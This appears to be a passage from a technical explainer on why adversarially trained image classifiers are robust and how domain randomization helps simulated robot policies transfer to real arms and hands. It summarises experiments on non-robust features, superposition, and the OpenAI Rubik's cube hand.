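Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, three methods for improving robustness. The networks were about as accurate as one another, both with and without attacks. Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES produced fairly similar invariances, but the similarity scores for the other pairs were only around 0.5. Networks can evidently become about equally robust without ignoring the same things.

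### Predictive but fragile features

These measurements describe what robust training changes but not why it makes a network robust. One explanation starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ:

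$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A *non-robust feature*, such as the faint cat texture described earlier, satisfies the first condition but not the second. Standard training uses any feature that predicts the label, including some that people may not be able to see. On this account, adversarial training works by making the network stop relying on non-robust features.

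Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering the training data. In their first experiment, for each CIFAR-10 picture x, they used feature inversion to make a new picture with the same features in an adversarially trained network. The search started from a randomly chosen picture, so any features that network ignored should have no relation to the label of x. They then trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial training.

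Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Standard, on the new pictures | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

Changing the images made the new network somewhat robust to small attacks, even though its training involved no adversary. It had almost no robustness at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

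In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network would give it a wrong label, then used that wrong label for training. A dog with an imperceptible change might be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with randomly chosen labels, a new network trained only on such pictures labelled 62.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so a network relying on visible content would consistently answer wrongly. The network still scored 33.4%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs.

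Photographs that no adversary has altered also contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. When ImageNet pictures were filtered to leave only the finest detail, they looked plain grey to people, but networks trained on them still labelled about half of the test pictures correctly.

Critics have questioned how much this account explains. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels did not learn to classify real photographs. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that fragile features are one source of vulnerability.

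*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the fragile patterns are useful at all, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper also found that networks trained on pictures like those in the first experiment are less robust than adversarially trained ones, and took this as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the network trained on the new pictures had apparently gone back to fragile features, since it could still find them in pictures made to exclude them. When the researchers inverted this network's features, the results looked like the starting images, as they do for a standard network.

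### Two kinds of adversarial image

Nakkiran's images suggest that an attack can exploit either a pattern in the data or a weakness of one particular network. Crawford and colleagues distinguish these cases by training four more networks with the same design but different starting weights. If an adversarial change also shifts the average output of these four, it has probably altered a feature that networks of this kind generally learn. Otherwise, they call the image an *adversarial bug*. They measure the shift on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes.

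They then attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. One attack was ordinary projected gradient descent, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The other also required the four extra networks to keep the original label, as Nakkiran's attack had. They then applied the training augmentations to the attacked images.

| Attack | Wrong target label kept after augmentation | Original label restored |
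|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Designed not to fool other networks | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The restored labels don't amount to a defence, because neither attack accounted for the augmentations. An attacker who expected the augmentations could search for a change that survives them, as attackers have done against other random transformations. Augmenting the images also did almost nothing against the ordinary attack.

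In the comparison, flipping or cropping an ordinary adversarial image left the network's answer unchanged, much as it would for a natural photograph. The same small alterations usually changed the answer around adversarial bugs. Training on random variations had made the network invariant to them for images with familiar features, including fragile ones, but had not removed the narrow regions in which it gives a wrong answer.

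As attacks on a standard network get larger, fewer of the successful ones exploit bugs and more use features that other networks share. Crawford and colleagues counted an image as a bug if its shift was below 0.10. By that standard, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual limit.

Adversarial training helped with both weaknesses. It raised the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter shared features from 0.013 to 0.051 (about 3/255 to 13/255), and bugs also took larger changes to produce. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for flat minima by training against small harmful shifts in the weights, reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but altering shared features still took a change of only 0.013. The network trained this way had an accuracy of 7.5% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for standard training.

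All of this assumes that separately trained networks share features and not weaknesses. Two networks of the same design could share a weakness for reasons unrelated to the data, and the test would then mistakenly count it as a feature.

### Features that share neurons

Another explanation attributes the problem to how a network stores its features. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

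This *interference* does little harm when only a few features are active at a time, as with most natural inputs. But an adversary can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. Activating each of the others by 0.1 raises the first feature by only 0.01, but activating all 50 raises it by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them:

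$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a negative b can suppress small amounts of interference. The experimenters controlled superposition by changing how often the 100 numbers were zero. When most of them are usually zero, a network can store more of them at once, because they seldom interfere. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition generally made larger errors under attack, although errors dipped at one arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment and trained such networks on attacked inputs. Superposition fell, and interference between features was about half as strong in one robust network as in a non-robust one.

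In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly. They used ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of four strengths, including zero. For each network, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, which tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a long list of learned features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a many-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

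The ResNet result does not favour this account over the one by Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training removes fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and that alone should make its activations easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Both accounts may also be right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from seemingly mislabelled pictures because adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features.

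### Whether internal invariance causes the robustness

Adversarially trained networks are more robust than standard ones and have more human-like invariances, but the training could produce both without one depending on the other. Feather and colleagues looked for a closer connection across 26 vision networks and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between robustness and the recognizability of late-stage metamers, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

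Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet. One filters out fine detail before each downsampling step, and the other has a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, and more robust than the original, but people recognized the filtering network's metamers much more often. They conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognizable.

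These comparisons concern invariances that a network has and people lack. Robustness in an ε-ball instead requires a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore. A network can do that and still classify some patch of noise as a dog. The weak correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that robust networks must see as people do, but it leaves open whether keeping features stable under small pixel changes makes a network robust.

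Completely invariant features would guarantee an unchanged output. Features in real networks are only partly invariant, so whether the predicted label changes depends on how far they move, in which direction, and how close they are to the classifier's boundary.

Measuring how steadier features affect robustness would require making the features steadier without changing the rest of the network. None of the experiments described here does this. Ilyas and colleagues changed the training pictures, Gorton and Lewis changed how often their small networks' inputs were zero, and sharpness-aware minimization steers training toward flatter minima. Each intervention affected robustness, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, but the evidence concerns the data, the interference or the flatness rather than the steadiness of the features. Huang and colleagues intervened on activations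 directly by training a classifier's activations to resemble a diffusion model's. This improved robust accuracy, but it gave the classifier different features as well as possibly steadier ones.

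## Domain randomization in robots and simulated agents

Unlike a classifier, which labels a picture once, a robot acts many times in a row and observes the results, so it can discover how slippery a surface is and adjust its movements. Domain randomization, which is augmentation inside a simulator, can therefore teach a robot to ignore a variation or to adapt to it.

### From simulator to robot

Domain randomization trains a *policy*, the network that chooses a robot's actions, in four steps:

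1. Engineers choose which simulator parameters to vary, such as friction or the colour of the table, and set a range for each.
2. At the start of each *episode*, or attempt at the task, the simulator draws a random value for every parameter.
3. The policy attempts the task, and training adjusts its weights to raise its reward. The next episode uses new random values.
4. After many episodes, the engineers run the policy on the real robot without training it further.

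The method assumes that the real world matches, or nearly matches, one of the possible variations. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states this assumption formally and adds that nobody knows in advance which randomization will work. Engineers therefore adjust the randomization after seeing how the real robot performs, so real results influence the policy's training even though it never trains on real data.

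Domain randomization is older than deep learning. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers in 1995 added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during training and achieved arguably the first transfer from a simulator to a real robot. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) describes Jakobi's 1997 proposal to completely randomize any part of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomize the rest.

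### Varying what the camera sees

Tobin and colleagues trained a separate network to locate each of eight geometric shapes, using only simulated images with random colours and patterns. On 480 real webcam photographs, the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on a cluttered table.

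Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. With exactly 1,000 textures, training on 10,000 images worked about as well as training on 1,000 images. Tobin and colleagues also left out other kinds of variation one at a time. The table gives the average error on real photographs in centimetres.

| Training | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
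| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No stray objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Networks trained without stray objects were almost as accurate as before when the target was alone, but four times less accurate when other objects lay on the table. Random textures and lights had not made them ignore neighbouring objects. The invariance did carry over to new objects of a similar kind. A network trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes could also find it among food packages that were not in its training data, and the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts.

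In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a network to estimate the orientation of a cube held by a robot hand, using images from three cameras. Without randomized training images, its average error was 4.0 degrees in simulation and 128.8 degrees on the real hand, about as bad as guessing at random. Randomizing the images changed the average error to 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on the real hand.

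### What random colours change inside an agent

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reach for a red ball with one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco. All the agents received a small camera image, and some also received readings from the arm's joints. For half of the agents, the simulator changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step.

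Dai and colleagues then tested the agents with the simulator's ordinary colours, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the percentage of targets the agents reached.

| Agent | Unaltered | Red cube added | Dim light | Reflective surface | Camera moved 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, joint readings | 100.0 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Fetch, joint readings, random colours | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 15.3 |
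| Jaco, joint readings | 99.5 | 25.8 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 39.9 |
| Jaco, joint readings, random colours | 99.1 | 97.0 | 44.2 | 94.6 | 35.6 |
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5 | 27.4 | 87.4 | 73.4 | 39.4 |
| Jaco, camera only, random colours | 65.0 | 63.6 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 14.1 |

Agents trained with joint readings and random colours were hardly affected by a red cube or a reflective surface, neither of which appeared in training. They performed badly when the camera was moved, and random colours made agents for the Jaco arm more sensitive to dim light. Training did not vary the camera's position or the lighting on the ball.

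The camera-only Jaco agents succeeded almost every time with random colours but only 65.0% of the time with the simulator's plain colours. Dai and colleagues had expected the plain scenes to be easier and to fall within the range of the random scenes. Training that could in principle include real-world conditions is evidently not enough for reliable transfer.

Random colours also changed which inputs the agents used. When Dai and colleagues made the arm invisible, Jaco agents trained with joint readings and random colours still reached 91.6% of the targets, compared with 0.1% for those trained without random colours. Since the arm's appearance kept changing during training, the randomized agents had learned to work out its position from the joint readings. Fetch agents trained the same way reached only 2.3% of the targets, so an agent may not learn to use joint readings like this even when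 it has them.

In the second layer of the network, Fetch agents trained without random colours had many filters that responded simply to red, while those trained with random colours had filters that responded to patterns resembling a red ball surrounded by blue-green. Dai and colleagues also report that random colours made the activations for normal and altered scenes overlap more, which is a sign of representational invariance. They had expected the randomized networks to spread information over more filters, so that losing one would matter less, but their tests of switching off individual filters did not support this.

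Mozifian and colleagues explain such results causally. Changing a texture intervenes on a feature that affects neither the reward nor how objects move, so it discourages the policy from relying on that feature. The changes need not look realistic, but they must affect properties that also vary in the real world. They also found that adding an explicit objective for invariance worked better than randomization alone, including on a real Jaco arm. This agrees with the earlier classifier results, where penalizing changes in output worked better than plain augmentation.

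### When ignoring a variation is a mistake

Friction does affect how objects move, so a policy that ignores it may fail. Suppose a robot must give a puck one push so that it slides exactly 1 m. A puck launched at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ travels

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The right speed is 1.4 m/s when μ is 0.1 and 2.8 m/s when μ is 0.4. A launch at 1.98 m/s, midway between the two in proportion, sends the puck 2 m on the slippery surface and 0.5 m on the rough one. No fixed speed works on both, so the robot has to adapt.

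The robot could start with a gentle test push. At 0.5 m/s, the puck slides 12.7 cm on the slippery surface and 3.2 cm on the rough one. The robot can then calculate the friction and choose the right speed for the remaining distance. It needs memory to do this, because it can't calculate the friction from the puck's position and speed at a single moment.

A robot can also keep its hand on the puck and drag it to the target, so that how far the puck would slide by itself hardly matters. Randomizing the physics therefore encourages adaptation only if no single strategy for the task works well under all conditions.

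A change in friction changes the best decision, as do the shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorems, whereas a change in texture leaves the correct answer the same, as do changes inside an ε-ball.

### Pushing a puck with a real arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used random physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction, from 0.1 to 5. A second network, used only in training to score the policy's actions, received the true parameters, but the policy did not because they would be unavailable on the real robot.

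The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for four policies. One had a learned memory, one received the last eight states and actions, and two received only the current state.

| Policy | Random physics in training | Simulation | Real arm | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned memory | Yes | 91 | 89 | 28 |
| Last eight steps | Yes | 87 | 70 | 20 |
| Current state only | Yes | 83 | 67 | 12 |
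| Current state only | No | 51 | 0 | 10 |

Randomizing the physics clearly helped, since the policy trained without it failed in every real-world attempt. The evidence for memory is weaker. The policy with learned memory succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts and the one that received only the current state succeeded in 8 of 12, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. A policy without memory can still do fairly well at this task, because its input shows where the puck has stopped and it can push the puck again.

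Peng and colleagues also trained policies with learned memory while holding one kind of variation fixed. On the real arm, the success rate fell from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Success fell most without timing variations or sensor noise, which changed at every step. Memory can help with noise by averaging several measurements, so these success rates don't show that the policy estimated the friction.

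The policy also succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, a change they had not simulated.

### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI's robot hand provides more direct evidence of adaptation. Akkaya and colleagues trained its control policy with *automatic domain randomization*, which starts from a single simulated environment matched to the real hand. The algorithm repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one end of its current range and draws the others at random. It extends the range at that end if the policy's average performance exceeds an upper threshold, and shrinks it if performance falls below a lower one.

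They first tested the method on turning a block to a series of requested orientations, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time with automatically chosen ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Policies that perform almost equally well in simulation can thus perform very differently in reality.

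Training with the same hand-picked ranges had produced an average of 18.8 successes in OpenAI's earlier work, before changes to the robot and the simulator. The best policy trained with automatic randomization averaged 32.0. It trained on wider ranges, but also for longer and with more computing power, so its lead does not come from the wider ranges alone. Each policy made only ten attempts on the real hand.

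Starting with a narrow range also made training faster. Akkaya and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges took longer to learn when the ranges were wider.

The hand then manipulated a Rubik's cube, while ordinary software chose which faces to turn. The project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience in total, and the best policy trained for months. That policy completed a sequence of 43 face turns and cube flips, equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube, in two of ten attempts. In those tests, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand failed to complete the sequence in all ten attempts.

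### What the hand's memory contained

Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials to see whether the policy adapted during use. Its weights were fixed, so it could adapt only through its memory. The first cube flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the memory after the tenth flip, the next flip was slower, but later flips sped up again. Changing the simulated physics had a similar effect and also caused more failures. After they disabled a random joint, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined.

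Erasing the memory is the most informative of these tests because the physics stayed the same. The slow first flip is weaker evidence because its speed also depends on the cube's random starting position.

Akkaya and colleagues next trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial, but their accuracy rose above 80% within seconds, even though the policy had not been explicitly trained to store the cube's size. Predictions of the cube's mass were only 50% to 60% accurate. They suggest that mass may matter less to the task.

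In a more detailed test, the small network had to place the cube in one of eight size categories. Its uncertainty levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to guessing among four categories. For the block task, predictions of size were 68% accurate for the policy trained on the narrowest randomization ranges and 83% accurate for the one trained on the widest of the four tested.

The predictions show that the memory contained information about size, and the test with erased memory shows that the policy used something in its memory. Neither result shows that the policy used the size information, but together they make it likely that the policy estimated some physical properties and adjusted its movements accordingly.

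If so, the policy was robust without being invariant in the usual sense. It could flip cubes of different sizes, but its activations encoded the size and its actions probably depended on it. Its memory also held part of what a model of variation would contain, namely which variation was present. The tests don't show whether the policy could predict how a cube of another size would behave.

### Why memory helps in theory

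*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves how well a policy with memory can do when trained with domain randomization. The proof assumes that one of the simulator's M possible settings matches the real world exactly. Training draws each setting equally often and finds the policy with the highest possible average reward. The *gap* is how much less reward this policy collects in the real world than the best policy for the real world would.

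Suppose the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Over H steps, the gap is then at most a constant times

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

This bound on total loss grows roughly with the square root of H. If the robot runs four times as long, the bound about doubles, so the bound on loss per step about halves. If any two settings also differ clearly in the result of at least one action, the bound grows only with powers of log H, because the robot can identify the right setting early and act almost perfectly from then on. Without memory, the worst-case loss per step doesn't shrink, however long the robot runs.

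Chen and colleagues prove the bound without analyzing what the trained policy does. They construct another policy that explores, learns about its environment and has a gap of at most C in every setting. The trained policy has at least as high an average reward, so its gaps over all M settings add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, and in the worst case the whole loss falls on the one setting that matches the real world, so the real gap is at most MC. The factor M arises because training maximizes average reward, which allows a policy to do very badly in one setting if it does well in the others.

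The guarantee fails if mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot that learns about friction by pushing the puck off the table can't use what it has learned. The guarantee also weakens when there are infinitely many settings, because the main part of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a setting close to the real world.

That probability can be tiny. If 95 independent parameters each had to fall in the correct half of their range, only about one draw in 4 × 10²⁸ would succeed. Many parameters probably have little effect on the task, so many more draws may be close enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why Peng's arm worked.

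Researchers are still studying which kinds of policy suit domain randomization. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers groups of systems that a single linear controller can stabilize only if it uses recent history as well as the current state.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let x be a robot's distance from its target position. In one system, x is multiplied by 1.5 at every step, and in the other by −1.5. The controller may add a correction u. If u is −k times the current x, the multipliers become 1.5 − k and −1.5 − k. Both must lie between −1 and 1 for x to shrink, which is impossible because they always differ by 3. But if the correction is −0.8 times the *previous* x, the systems become

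$$x_{t+1}=\pm1.5\,x_t-0.8\,x_{t-1}$$

and x dies away in both. Starting from 1, with no earlier movement, its size goes 1, 1.5, 1.45, 0.98, 0.30 and so on, with smaller and smaller swings.

This controller uses the same rule in both systems without identifying which one it is in. A policy can therefore benefit from memory without identifying the physics, so it is useful to test what the memory contains.

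### Random and adversarial variation

Engineers can also train a policy against an adversary that chooses the physics or pushes the robot in the most harmful way. Suppose the robot must launch the puck with one push and no test, and the two surfaces are equally common. Training to minimize the average miss leads to a speed of 1.4 m/s, which puts the puck on target on the slippery surface but 75 cm short on the rough one. Training to minimize the worst miss leads to 1.77 m/s, which puts the puck 60 cm too far on the slippery surface and 60 cm short on the rough one.

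Worst-case training reduces the largest miss by 15 cm, but the puck no longer stops exactly on target on the slippery surface. Its advantage would be much greater if the slippery surface came up less than one time in five, because average training would then lead to a speed of 2.8 m/s, which sends the puck 3 m too far there. With a test push, the robot could succeed on both surfaces, so in this example adaptation helps much more than choosing between the two training objectives.

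Pinto and colleagues proposed training with an adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). That year, Peng and colleagues noted that such methods had worked only between simulators. By 2019, according to Akkaya and colleagues, Pinto's group had shown that adversarial training also helped policies transfer to physical robots.

Akkaya and colleagues used a similar approach for their own robot hand, to cover physical effects missing from the simulator, but replaced the trained adversary with random networks. They did not compare the two, so their success doesn't show that random disturbances work as well as those chosen by an adversary.

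Automatic domain randomization resembles an adversary in that it tests the policy at the ends of each parameter's range. But it sets only one parameter to an extreme at a time, so it may miss a harmful combination such as a heavy cube with low friction. It also shrinks a range when the policy does badly at the end of it, whereas an adversary would keep returning to that weakness. An adversary with too much freedom could make the task impossible, and the policy would then learn nothing. Akkaya and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy trained with random variation might never learn if its environments were too difficult from the start.

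### Small attacks on a robot's inputs

Randomizing colours or physics does not train a policy on the worst pixel change within an ε-ball. None of these robot experiments measured robust accuracy against such attacks, but there is little reason to expect it to be high, since the classifier that Sehwag and colleagues trained on many physical variations had zero robust accuracy.

A policy that tolerates random noise can still be vulnerable to adversarial changes. Dai and colleagues found that, for Jaco agents that received joint readings, training with random colours raised the success rate on noisy images from 47.8% to 89.6%. Each image contained 12,288 numbers. If the policy is roughly linear for small changes, the earlier calculation for classifiers applies, and an adversarially chosen change can affect the policy's output about 111 times (√12,288) as much as random noise of the same length.

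The difference is smaller for policies that receive a short list of measurements. Peng's policy received 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck, so the same reasoning gives a factor of about 7. Random sensor noise may therefore protect such a policy better than it protects one that uses images. An attacker who can falsify the measurements at every step could still steer the arm off course.

Adaptation also gives an attacker another point to attack. In the example with a test push, suppose the puck slides 3.2 cm on the rough surface but the attacker adds 1 cm to the measurement. The robot calculates a friction coefficient of 0.30 instead of 0.40, launches the puck at 2.39 m/s instead of 2.76 m/s, and leaves it 24 cm short of the target. A second measurement after the launch would reveal the mistake, and the robot could correct it if allowed another push, unless the attacker falsified that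 measurement too.
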